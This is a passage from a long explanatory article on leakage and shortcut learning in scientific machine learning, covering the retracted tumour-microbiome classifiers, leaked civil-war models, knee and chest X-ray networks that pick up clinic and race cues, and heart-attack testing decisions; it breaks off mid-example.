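Suppose, for example, that one centre sequenced every tumour of type A and another sequenced every tumour of type B. Nobody found a certain virus in any sample, and the software first gives each zero a value of 3.00. It then compares the two centres across all the microbes and, as a result, adds 0.07 to every value from the first centre and 0.09 to every value from the second.

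| Sample | Tumour type | Used for | Virus reads | Value after normalisation | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Training | 0 | 3.07 | A |
| 2 | A | Training | 0 | 3.07 | A |
| 3 | B | Training | 0 | 3.09 | B |
| 4 | B | Training | 0 | 3.09 | B |
| 5 | A | Testing | 0 | 3.07 | A |
| 6 | A | Testing | 0 | 3.07 | A |
| 7 | B | Testing | 0 | 3.09 | B |
| 8 | B | Testing | 0 | 3.09 | B |

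The classifier learns from the four training samples that a value below 3.08 means type A. It then uses the normalised column to classify all four test samples correctly, even though the column of zeros contained no information about the tumours.

A held-out test cannot expose this fault, because the software changed all eight values before anyone divided the samples into training and test sets. Holding out more samples, or dividing them differently, would give the same perfect score. To expose the fault, the researchers would need to test a type B tumour from the first centre. Its value would be 3.07, and the classifier would wrongly call it type A.

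Gihawi and colleagues could not say exactly where the normalisation by Poore's team had gone wrong, but they could show that it had, because the team had published the counts from before and after. They picked out 16,567 samples and 170 rare genera for which every original count was zero, so a classifier could learn nothing from those counts. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values, which were available for 66 of the genera, and ran the original team's code on the 12,803 samples from primary tumours.

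The classifiers correctly identified a median of 94% of tumours of their target type and ruled out a median of 90% of the others. Of the 32 classifiers, 14 had an AUC at least as high as their published versions. The result of this negative control does not depend on anyone's opinion about which microbes can live in a tumour.

### The original team's defence

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that they had never given the normalisation software the cancer type. The invented example shows why withholding it is not enough. The software in that example received only the sequencing centre, but the tumour type could be inferred from the centre. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer report that centre and cancer type were also closely linked in the real data.

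In an earlier reply, Poore's team argued that the differences in the normalised values for the shrimp virus, about 0.006, were too small to matter. But a classifier that uses cut-offs can use any gap, however small.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues made a better argument by comparing the original counts with the normalised ones inside individual sequencing centres. They found that classifiers trained on either version did equally well and relied on similar microbes. The original counts therefore contained some information about the type of cancer, and normalisation cannot have been the only source of the signal. This result does not explain how the classifiers could identify tumours from empty data.

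They also shuffled the cancer labels, and accuracy fell as it should. But shuffling shows only that a result is not due to chance, so this control could not have detected the fault in the normalisation. If someone shuffled the tumour types in the table above, the classifier would fail even though every value still indicated which centre it came from.

The two sides also disagreed about contamination in the database. Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA in only about 1% of its genomes. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, reply that even one contaminating fragment can match tens of thousands of human reads, because it is often a sequence that occurs many times in the human genome. However, the classifiers performed about as well when Sepich-Poore's team removed every genus with a contaminated genome, and Ge's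 team does not explain this result in their reply.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues attributed the much lower counts in the reanalysis to a human reference genome that did not exist in 2020. This is a reasonable defence of the researchers' conduct but not of their counts, because reads removed using a better copy of the human genome were almost certainly human.

Differences between hospitals may account for some of the signal that remained in the original counts. The blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (gtonkinhill, 2023) notes that samples sequenced at one centre came from different hospitals, which often treated different cancers. After gtonkinhill used healthy tissue to remove background microbes and then corrected for the hospital, a classifier was right only 6% of the time across 1,809 tumours of 16 types, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common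 type.

This doesn't rule out a real signal. As the post acknowledges, bacteria linked to a cancer may also live in the healthy tissue around it, and removing them would hide a true difference. If each hospital supplies samples of mostly one type of cancer, correcting for the hospital can also remove the effect of the cancer. No statistical method can fully separate the two effects in samples collected this way.

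### Retractions and newer evidence

*Nature* retracted the study in June 2024. In the retraction notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch, the editors say that expert reviewers had considered the criticisms and the reply, and that the affected conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Rob Knight, who led the research, called the retraction warranted but said the main conclusions were still true.

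*Retraction Note* (Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, 2025) withdrew a paper that had used the same data to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida and colleagues had repeated their analysis with updated methods and could not reproduce the results. Another study that used the data had predicted survival in breast cancer partly from *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in very hot water on the sea floor. Gihawi and colleagues found no reads from it in their breast cancer samples.

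Ge and colleagues extended the recount to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and published the final version in 2025. Half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers. Baker's yeast was one of the most widespread species, and they thought most of the common species had come from laboratories or people who handled the samples.

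They left out the RNA-sequencing samples, although these made up most of the original dataset. The laboratories had collected the RNA with a method that catches molecules with a long chemical tail. Bacterial RNA lacks this tail, so any bacteria in those samples were almost certainly contamination. A biologist who knew how the laboratories had prepared the RNA could have raised this objection before anyone trained a model.

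Some cancers involve microbes. Ge and colleagues report more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* (2025) reports that they also found bacteria with known links to stomach and bowel cancer. Finding a few such species does not show that nearly every type of tumour has a distinctive microbiome.

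The wider question of whether cancers have distinctive microbes is still open. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the newer datasets that the two sides had produced. For about 20 of 24 cancer types, the microbes in one dataset were more similar to those for the same cancer in the other dataset than to those for different cancers. Ma's team concluded that these signatures are biological, not products of data processing.

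Their result makes it unlikely that one team's software created the whole pattern. But both teams started from largely the same samples. If a hospital or sequencing centre had contaminated those samples, both datasets would contain the same contaminants. Agreement between the datasets therefore cannot show that the microbes were in the patients.

Ma and colleagues also checked the datasets against tests for known infections. Both datasets identified papillomavirus well, but neither was reliable for hepatitis B or *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium linked to stomach cancer. Only the dataset from Ge's team detected Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours. Ma's team also tested one association in the laboratory and found that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster. This experiment is better evidence of that species' link to cancer than another classifier would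 be, although cells in a dish may not behave like a tumour in a patient.

The review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved for tissues that contain very little microbial DNA. The 2020 classifiers, however, relied on artefacts, so their accuracy was not evidence of a microbiome, even if researchers later find real microbes in some of the same cancers.

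### Eight kinds of leakage

The normalisation fault is an example of leakage, because the adjusted values encoded the tumour type. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight ways leakage happens.

| Kind of leakage | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the same cases it learned from |
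| Joint preprocessing | They normalise the data or fill in missing values using training and test cases together |
| Joint choice of features | They choose the features that work best across all cases, including the test cases |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in both the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | The model uses something that gives away the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure |
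| Temporal leakage | A model that should predict the future learns from events later than those in its test |
| Related cases | Training and test cases come from the same patients, but the researchers make a claim about new patients |
| Biased test sample | The test leaves out some of the cases the claim is about, such as borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last kind is leakage only in a broader sense than usual, since no information has to pass from the test set to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a model look more accurate than it is.

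Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, fewer than the 329 in the 2022 version of their survey. By May 2024, the list they keep online had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In one review of research on predicting court decisions, 156 of 171 papers had problems. The true total is probably higher, because most reviewers read only the papers and did not check the code. But the list can't be used to estimate what share of all machine-learning research has leakage, because it consists of reviews that found errors.

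### The civil war studies

The civil war papers used measures such as national income and type of government to predict where wars would begin, and leakage had made complex models look far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed 124 papers to the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and only those four claimed a large advantage for complex models. All four had appeared in leading journals.

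In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. If the software that fills a gap in a country's income figures can use the record of whether war broke out there, its estimate may partly reflect the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, so the problem spread between studies much as it did with the cancer data. The fourth paper used features that were proxies for the outcome.

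Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the models. The complex models then did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but it helped the complex ones more because they are better at picking up accidental patterns.

Even without leakage, some of the comparisons were weak. Nine of the 12 papers did not report how uncertain the differences between models were. One paper tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than the simpler alternatives.

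Kapoor and Narayanan stress that reading the four papers would not have revealed the leakage. The features were ones a political scientist would expect, so none stood out as the shrimp virus did in the cancer study. A microbiologist could see from that study's feature list that something was probably wrong, but not what had caused it. The description of the methods would even have been reassuring, since it truthfully stated that the normalisation did not use cancer type. In both cases, other researchers found the faults by working with the data.

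### What researchers can do about leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a model info sheet, a form with 21 questions, and publish it with their results. The researchers have to argue that they kept the test data separate at every step, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population their claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four civil war papers and found that it would have revealed the leakage in each.

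Deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject, so domain experts need to help fill in the form. If the developers in the cancer study had used it, someone would have had to explain why a shrimp virus should help to identify a cancer of the adrenal gland. The form would also have prompted the developers to ask whether they had normalised the training and test samples together.

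Researchers can fill in the form wrongly, and nobody can check their answers without the code and data. The form may then give reviewers false confidence, particularly in fields where few people know machine learning. It also covers only leakage. Kraken counted human sequencing reads as bacteria, which was a measurement error, so a team could have answered all 21 questions correctly without noticing it.

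Ma and colleagues recommend that researchers studying tumour microbes repeat their analysis many times with the samples shuffled, to see how many associations arise by chance. In most types of cancer, they found no more links between microbes and kinds of cell than shuffled data would produce. Shuffling is useful for discarding weak findings, but it cannot distinguish a microbe in a tumour from one that a hospital added to the sample. The shuffling in the original team's defence has the same limitation.

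Detecting contamination requires physical controls, such as blank samples that go through the same collection and sequencing as the tumours. Laboratories still have no internationally agreed procedure for this work, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*. The test with empty data is much easier to adopt because it needs no new samples. Any team that normalises its data can run the test before publishing, and outsiders can run it if the team releases its data from before and after normalisation, as Poore's team did.

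## Pain, beer drinking and race predicted from X-rays

### Beer and refried beans

The test with empty data in the cancer case removed all information from the inputs and checked whether the model still worked. A negative control can also keep the real inputs and give the model something absurd to predict. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which no radiologist would expect an X-ray to show.

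The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 with knee arthritis or a high risk of it. ZME Science reports that the team had more than 25,000 images. According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be 'double-edged sword' in medical research*, the patients had also answered surveys about their diet, and their answers served as the labels. The model was ResNet18, a small standard neural network for classifying images.

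ZME Science reports 73% accuracy for beer and 63% for beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports the same numbers as AUCs of 0.73 and 0.63. AUC measures how often the model ranks a pair of patients correctly, while accuracy is the share of patients it classifies correctly.

According to ZME Science, the same kind of network could also predict from these images the patient's sex (98.7% accuracy), the clinic that took the X-ray (98.2%) and the patient's race (92.1%). The team could also predict the manufacturer of the machine and the year of the image. Koback, Hill and colleagues had predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy in an earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024). They also found that the clinics' patients differed in background and health outcomes, so a model that recognises the clinic already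 has some information about the patient.

An invented example shows how well a model can predict beer avoidance without using any information about the knee. Suppose two clinics each have 100 patients, and 70 avoid beer at the first clinic but only 30 at the second. A model that identifies only the clinic gives everyone at the first clinic the same score and everyone at the second a lower one. For a random avoider and a random drinker, there is a 49% chance that the avoider comes from the first clinic and the drinker from the second, in which case the model ranks them correctly. There is a 42% chance that both come from the same clinic, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70.

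Some of these cues are real anatomy rather than faults in the images. Bones differ between men and women, who may also differ in how much beer they drink, so a model could partly predict beer drinking by inferring the patient's sex from the knee. The experiment still shows that a model can predict a trait from an X-ray when the trait has left no mark on the knee.

The team tried to remove the unwanted cues before training. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful", because the models learned other patterns instead. Hill says a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another it had previously ignored. A developer who removes the hospital's label from the corner of an image therefore can't assume the model can no longer identify the hospital.

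NHPR states that the models used variables such as location and scanner type to work out who drank beer. The researchers were more careful. Health Imaging quotes them as warning that a model that can learn to spot a variable does not necessarily use it when trained for another task, and that their results show only that it could. The same distinction comes up again with race.

Developers can use this method too. If a network predicts a new disease from a set of X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, and the same network predicts beer drinking from the same X-rays with an AUC of 0.73, then the first result is weak evidence that the disease is visible in them. A stricter test is to shuffle the disease labels only among patients of the same clinic, sex and age group. Unlike the fully shuffled labels in the cancer dispute, these labels still correlate with clinic, sex and age, but no longer match individual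 patients, so any remaining accuracy comes from those three factors.

### Pain that the standard grade does not explain

Three years before the beer experiment, Emma Pierson and four colleagues used the Osteoarthritis Initiative's X-rays to study why Black patients with knee arthritis report much more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad. Earlier research had pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress or social isolation. The other possibility was that the X-rays showed the cause but doctors graded them in a way that missed it. The cause affects treatment, because surgery and physiotherapy treat the knee but do little about stress.

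Radiologists grade knees from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in white British populations. A model trained to reproduce this grade would also miss whatever the grade misses. Pierson's team therefore trained a neural network to predict how much pain the patient reported in the knee instead. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features radiologists record, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

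The data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. The team developed the network on 2,877 of the patients and did not analyse the other 1,295 until the training procedure was final. Patients rated their pain on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average.

To see how much of this gap a measure of severity could account for, the team fitted an equation:

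pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between Black patients and other patients whose knees have the same severity. If differences in knee severity explained the whole gap, b would be zero.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in points | Share of the gap accounted for | Share of all variation in pain accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
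| None | 10.6 | | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% | 10% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% | 16% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 43% is 33% to 56%, so the advantage over the radiologists' grade is very unlikely to be chance. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the gaps in pain by income and education than the grade did. Both measures predict an individual's pain poorly, as the last column shows, but such a measure can still account for much of the difference between two groups.

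The team then imagined a rule that offered surgery to patients with both severe pain and severe damage. If the network's prediction replaced the radiologists' grade as the measure of damage, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this part speculative. They had evidence that something in the X-ray predicted these patients' pain, but not that surgery would relieve it.

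Stanford's artificial intelligence institute, HAI, announced the result under the heading "A Definitive Answer", but the researchers wrote that their findings needed validation in independent populations and that they could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

### Which shortcuts the pain study excluded

The beer experiment is a reason to re-examine the pain study, because networks can recognise the clinic and predict the patient's race from an X-ray. Either could help a network predict pain, since clinics differ in their patients and Black patients report more pain. Pierson's team had considered both problems and ran several controls.

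| Control | Result | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at four clinics and test at the fifth, for each clinic in turn | Network accounts for 31% of the racial gap on average, radiologists' grade for 7% | The network relies on recognising particular clinics | Cues that all five clinics share |
| Adjust for clinic, date, age, sex, weight, smoking, drinking and several other factors | The weight on the network's prediction falls from 0.94 to 0.77 | The prediction merely stands in for these factors | Partial reliance on them |
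| Adjust for race, income and education | The weight falls from 0.94 to 0.83 | The prediction merely stands in for these factors | Partial reliance on them |
| Train without any Black patients | Network accounts for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade does, against 4.9 times with a diverse training set of the same size | The whole result comes from a learned link between race and pain | About half of the result |
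| Make a heat map of influential regions | The network responds mostly to the joint | Reliance on a visible marker elsewhere | Cues spread across the image |

The first control is a fairly good check on whether the network predicted pain by recognizing the clinic, because a network that has never seen images from the fifth clinic cannot have learned how much pain its patients report. However, the share of the gap that the network accounted for fell from 43% to 31%, so recognizing clinics may have contributed to the original result. The five clinics also followed the same study protocol, which makes this test less demanding than one in an ordinary hospital.

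The controls for race are harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of Black patients and half of other patients have knee damage. Pain is scored so that higher means more pain. Damage adds 10 points, and stress adds another 10 for Black patients. Other patients then score 10 without damage and 20 with it, while Black patients score 20 without damage and 30 with it.

A network that detects both damage and race would predict all four numbers exactly. Black patients and other patients with a prediction of 20 have the same pain, so the equation would show no remaining gap. The network would appear to account for the whole gap, even though none of it comes from the knee in this example. The network would also pass the control for race, because its predictions are still right within each group. That control excludes a network that detects only race, but not one that detects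 real damage and then adds something for race.

Training without Black patients is the better test, because the network then cannot learn that Black patients report more pain. In the invented example, a network trained this way would account for none of the gap. The real one still accounted for 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade, or roughly 20% of the gap. According to Pierson's team, the figure is higher with diverse training sets because the network learns features that matter more in Black patients' knees. That could be right, but learning to recognise race would produce the same improvement. About a fifth of the gap therefore seems fairly safe from this objection, and the rest of the 43% depends on which explanation is correct.

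Researchers could separate the two explanations by training only on Black patients. The network could still learn any features specific to their knees, but it could not learn that race adds to pain, because every patient would be Black. The training data include only about 490 Black patients, so the test might need a larger dataset.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes the pain network as unable to identify patients' race. That claim is stronger than the controls support. Pierson's team checked that the prediction wasn't merely a stand-in for race, which is different from checking whether race can be recovered from it. The Dartmouth figure of 92.1% suggests that the X-rays do contain information about race, although about five in six patients in the pain study were not Black, so a model that always answered "not Black" would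 be right about 83% of the time.

Two other results suggest that the network found real damage. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose prediction was worse by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. A worse prediction was also associated with later deterioration in the radiologists' grade, though the effect was small. An oddity of one day's imaging would not easily produce these results, but a network that had partly learned race might if Black patients' knees got worse faster.

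### Race in chest X-rays

Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and most assume that the image doesn't show it. Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict race from chest X-rays, using three large American collections covering about 209,000 patients. The labels were the patients' self-reported race, which the researchers treat as a social category and not a biological one. The networks had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on held-out images and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two collections. Networks trained on CT scans, mammograms and neck X-rays could also predict race, although the AUC for mammograms was lower, at 0.81.

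No expert could confirm this by looking, so the team listed possible explanations and tried to eliminate them.

| Suspected explanation | Test | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Body size | X-rays, within groups of similar body-mass index | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Breast density | Density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density | Density and age | 0.61 |
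| Disease | Diagnoses alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Disease | X-rays in which doctors found nothing wrong | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |

Some of the tests measure how well a suspected factor predicts race by itself, and others keep the X-ray but remove the factor or hold it constant. The second kind is more convincing. An X-ray might show body size in far more detail than body-mass index does, so a low AUC for body-mass index alone wouldn't rule out body size as the explanation. The networks' success among people of similar body-mass index comes closer to ruling it out.

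Bone density was a plausible explanation, because studies had found higher average density in Black patients. Bone is the brightest part of an X-ray, so the team cut off the brightest values, and the AUC hardly changed. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. When the team trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each racial group, its AUC was only 0.75, which is weaker evidence against disease as the explanation than the results in the table. The drop may come from having fewer examples, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, but disease is still harder to rule out than body size.

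When the team then shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. The AUC was 0.64 to 0.72 for blurred images and 0.74 to 0.80 for images with added noise. The team also applied low-pass filters, which keep broad areas of light and dark and remove fine detail, and high-pass filters, which do the opposite. The networks did well with either type of filter until the filtering became severe. They still predicted race from some high-pass images that were so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

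No part of the image was essential. In most cases, a single square covering a ninth of the X-ray worked almost as well as the whole, and networks could use both the lungs and the area around them. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine also did well. The team could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions.

### Cues from how hospitals take the images

Researchers can rule out only the explanations they have thought of. Gichoya and colleagues argued that the networks did not depend on local differences in imaging, partly because all patients in two of the collections had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Later researchers examined that assumption.

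Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings contribute to the signal that models use to predict race. One such setting is the view, the direction from which the machine takes the picture. For instance, if patients of one race are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, the view can help predict race even within one hospital. Testing at another hospital would not reveal this if the same pattern held there.

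Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that Burns and colleagues could predict race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, with no information about where the pixels are. Gichoya's team had found that average brightness was useless for predicting race (AUC 0.50), so the signal must be in the spread of shades. Such a signal would survive cutting the image into squares, as the signal in the 2022 study did. The spread could reflect the patient's body or the machine's settings.

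*RadDiff* (2026) introduces software that describes in words how two sets of medical images differ. The researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients, and used the software to compare images that the network had confidently classified as White or Asian. They concluded that race can be predicted largely because of non-biological factors, such as how staff took the images. The comparison can't support such a strong claim, because the network may not use the differences the software found, and choosing only confident cases may exaggerate those differences.

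The elimination tests and the later work are compatible. The 2022 study made it unlikely that body size or any other single factor on its list explained the signal. Lotter's results explain part of the signal by a factor that was not on the list. It is still unsettled how much of the rest comes from the body.

### Accurate and still unsafe

The race signal is real by the usual standards. It appears in several kinds of image, remains detectable when the images are heavily degraded, and holds at other hospitals. These results don't make it safe for a diagnostic model to use.

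Suppose a hospital's records show a lung disease in 10% of one racial group and 5% of another. A patient from each group has the same faint shadow on their X-ray, and this shadow is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the first patient has a 50% chance of disease and the second about 32%. A model that uses race and flags everyone above 40% will flag the first patient but not the second.

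Both percentages are correct for those records. But the second group's rate may be low because doctors used to miss the disease in these patients, in which case the model will keep missing it. The rates may also differ at another hospital. A radiologist reviewing the two X-rays would see identical shadows and couldn't tell that the percentages differed because of race. Gichoya and colleagues stress this last point because hospitals often rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes.

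Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, that models trained on large collections of chest X-rays were more likely to misclassify ill patients as healthy if they came from under-served groups. Gichoya and colleagues suggested that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race. The team's experiments did not test this, because they trained networks to predict race, which shows only that the information is available in the images.

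Sutariya and Petersen tested how much information about race a diagnostic model retains. They trained a network to detect disease on one of the three collections, froze it, and then trained a small additional layer to predict race from the features the network had extracted. The AUC was 0.64, far below the AUC of about 0.97 for networks trained on race directly, which suggests that the diagnostic network had retained some information about race but not much. Their network had several protections against shortcuts, such as using only images taken from the front or back, so models built with less care may retain more.

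They also report two findings by Glocker and colleagues that weaken the case that diagnostic networks use race as a shortcut. The networks contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs, whose training would not have rewarded learning it. The differences in underdiagnosis also tended to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and how common each disease was in each group.

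However, MIT News (2024) describes a later study, by a team that included Gichoya, in which the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. The team was right to say only that these models "may be using" demographic shortcuts, since some other property of the models could cause both. Lotter's evidence is more direct, because reducing the influence of the technical settings also reduced the underdiagnosis bias. Changing a cue and seeing the errors change is much better evidence that a model relies on the cue than finding the cue inside the model.

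Removing the signal is difficult. Sutariya and Petersen tested cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs, and recommend it. On images from another hospital, cropping reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59, and diagnosis was almost as accurate as before. On images from the original hospital, the AUC for race did not fall. Blacking out everything except the lungs reduced the AUC for race on the other hospital's images further, to 0.57, but it also reduced the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. The reductions for race are small, and the Dartmouth team's experience suggests that a network may start using another cue when one is removed.

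Hospitals can at least measure errors separately for each group, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend, but to do so they must record patients' race. Measuring these errors is important because, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, 671 of the 882 AI-enabled medical devices that the American regulator had approved by May 2024 were for radiology. Haoran Zhang, one of that study's lead researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data where they have enough. This helps with differences between hospitals, but the models will also learn any tendency in the local records to miss disease in one group.

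### Whether explanation tools reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Developers often look for shortcuts with tools that explain a finished model. The most common tool for images is the heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the answer. It suits a cue such as the one in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, where a network depends on a text label added to the image. It is less suited to race. When Gichoya's team covered the regions that their heat maps highlighted, the networks could still predict race with an AUC of at least 0.67. The heat map in the pain study has the same weakness. It showed that the network responded to the joint, but it could not rule out a cue from the machine's settings, which would affect the joint as well as everything around it.

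Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested such tools on models in which they had planted shortcuts. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which the model had to estimate the stage of bone development. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

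The team first checked that each shortcut had worked. They took images that a model had not assigned to the target class, added the tag, and counted how often the prediction changed to that class. If it changed more than 85% of the time, they counted the model as relying on the shortcut. If it changed less than 10% of the time for every planted cue, they used the model as a sound one for comparison.

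They then tested three kinds of tool: heat maps, concept tests, and methods that find the training images that most influenced an answer. Concept tests measure how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag". When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept tests could both reveal a visible tag or stripes. Neither reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

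Heat maps might also lead an expert to reject a sound model, because they tended to highlight the tag in an image even when the model ignored it. For hand X-rays, the sound model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical.

In practice, the developer doesn't know in advance what the shortcut is, and the available images may not contain it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the tools' explanations of faulty and sound models on ordinary images without the tag, and concluded that the tools could not reliably reveal the problem. Their heat-map results are more ambiguous, because for three of the four methods the maps from the two models were only weakly similar (0.32 to 0.42), so the fault did change the maps. But a developer normally has only one model and no sound version to compare it with, and an unusual-looking map doesn't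 show what is wrong.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for use. Among those who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of the three tools. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the models. The median was 2 only among people who knew about the possible shortcuts and had the concept test. The participants were not radiologists, and a physician might notice something odd in a heat map of a chest, but could not recognise a cue that no human can see.

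*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a common way to score different tools on shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some of the tools may be effective. Like the earlier study, it scores tools by comparing models that have a shortcut with models that don't. A tool could do well on this comparison because its output contains a trace of the shortcut, but a person looking at one model might still miss it.

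Newer software such as *RadDiff* proposes possible cues in words, so the user doesn't have to think of them first. It can only propose differences that words can describe, so it may miss a slight shift in the spread of grey shades. Its suggestions also remain unconfirmed until someone removes or alters the cue and checks whether the model's answers change. The beer test showed that the knee X-rays contained usable cues before anyone had named them, but it could not show which of them another model, such as the one for pain, had used.

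## Heart attack tests that doctors did not order

In the knee study, every patient had reported how much pain they felt, so the researchers could check the network's predictions against those reports. But if a doctor decides not to test a patient for a heart attack and a model rates that patient as high-risk, there is no test result to show whether the doctor or the model was right.

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) looked for other ways to settle this kind of disagreement. The study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022, is one of the more careful attempts to show that a model was right and experts were wrong.

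### A model that disagreed in both directions

The heart attacks in the study are new blockages in the arteries that supply the heart. The symptoms can be as mild as nausea or a squeezing feeling in the chest, and acid reflux can cause similar ones. Doctors who suspect a blockage start with two cheap tests, neither of which can confirm it: an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, which damaged heart muscle releases.

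The definitive test is catheterization. A cardiologist guides an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for a blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can usually open a blockage during the same procedure with a small tube called a stent. Some patients first have a stress test, which makes the heart work harder to show whether its blood supply can keep up. Below, "testing" means catheterization or a stress test, not the two cheap checks.

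The data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, who would benefit less from invasive treatment. Doctors tested patients after 2.9% of the visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or heart surgery.

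The model was trained to predict whether a test would lead to treatment within 10 days. It used 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, including the main symptom and two years of earlier diagnoses and laboratory results. The researchers trained it on 75% of the patients and reported most results for the other 25%. It gave low risk scores to many patients whom doctors had tested, yet doctors had tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group.

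### Why test results cannot settle the dispute

This study has labels only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but 100 are pale and sweating and the other 100 look comfortable. The records don't mention this difference. Doctors test only the first 100 and find 40 blockages, so a model trained on the results gives everyone with this record a risk of 40%, including those who looked comfortable.

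| What the doctor sees | Tested | Model's prediction | Blockages found | True blockages if the doctors are right | True blockages if the doctors are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pale, sweating patients | Yes | 40% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 comfortable patients | No | 40% | No results | 2 | 40 |

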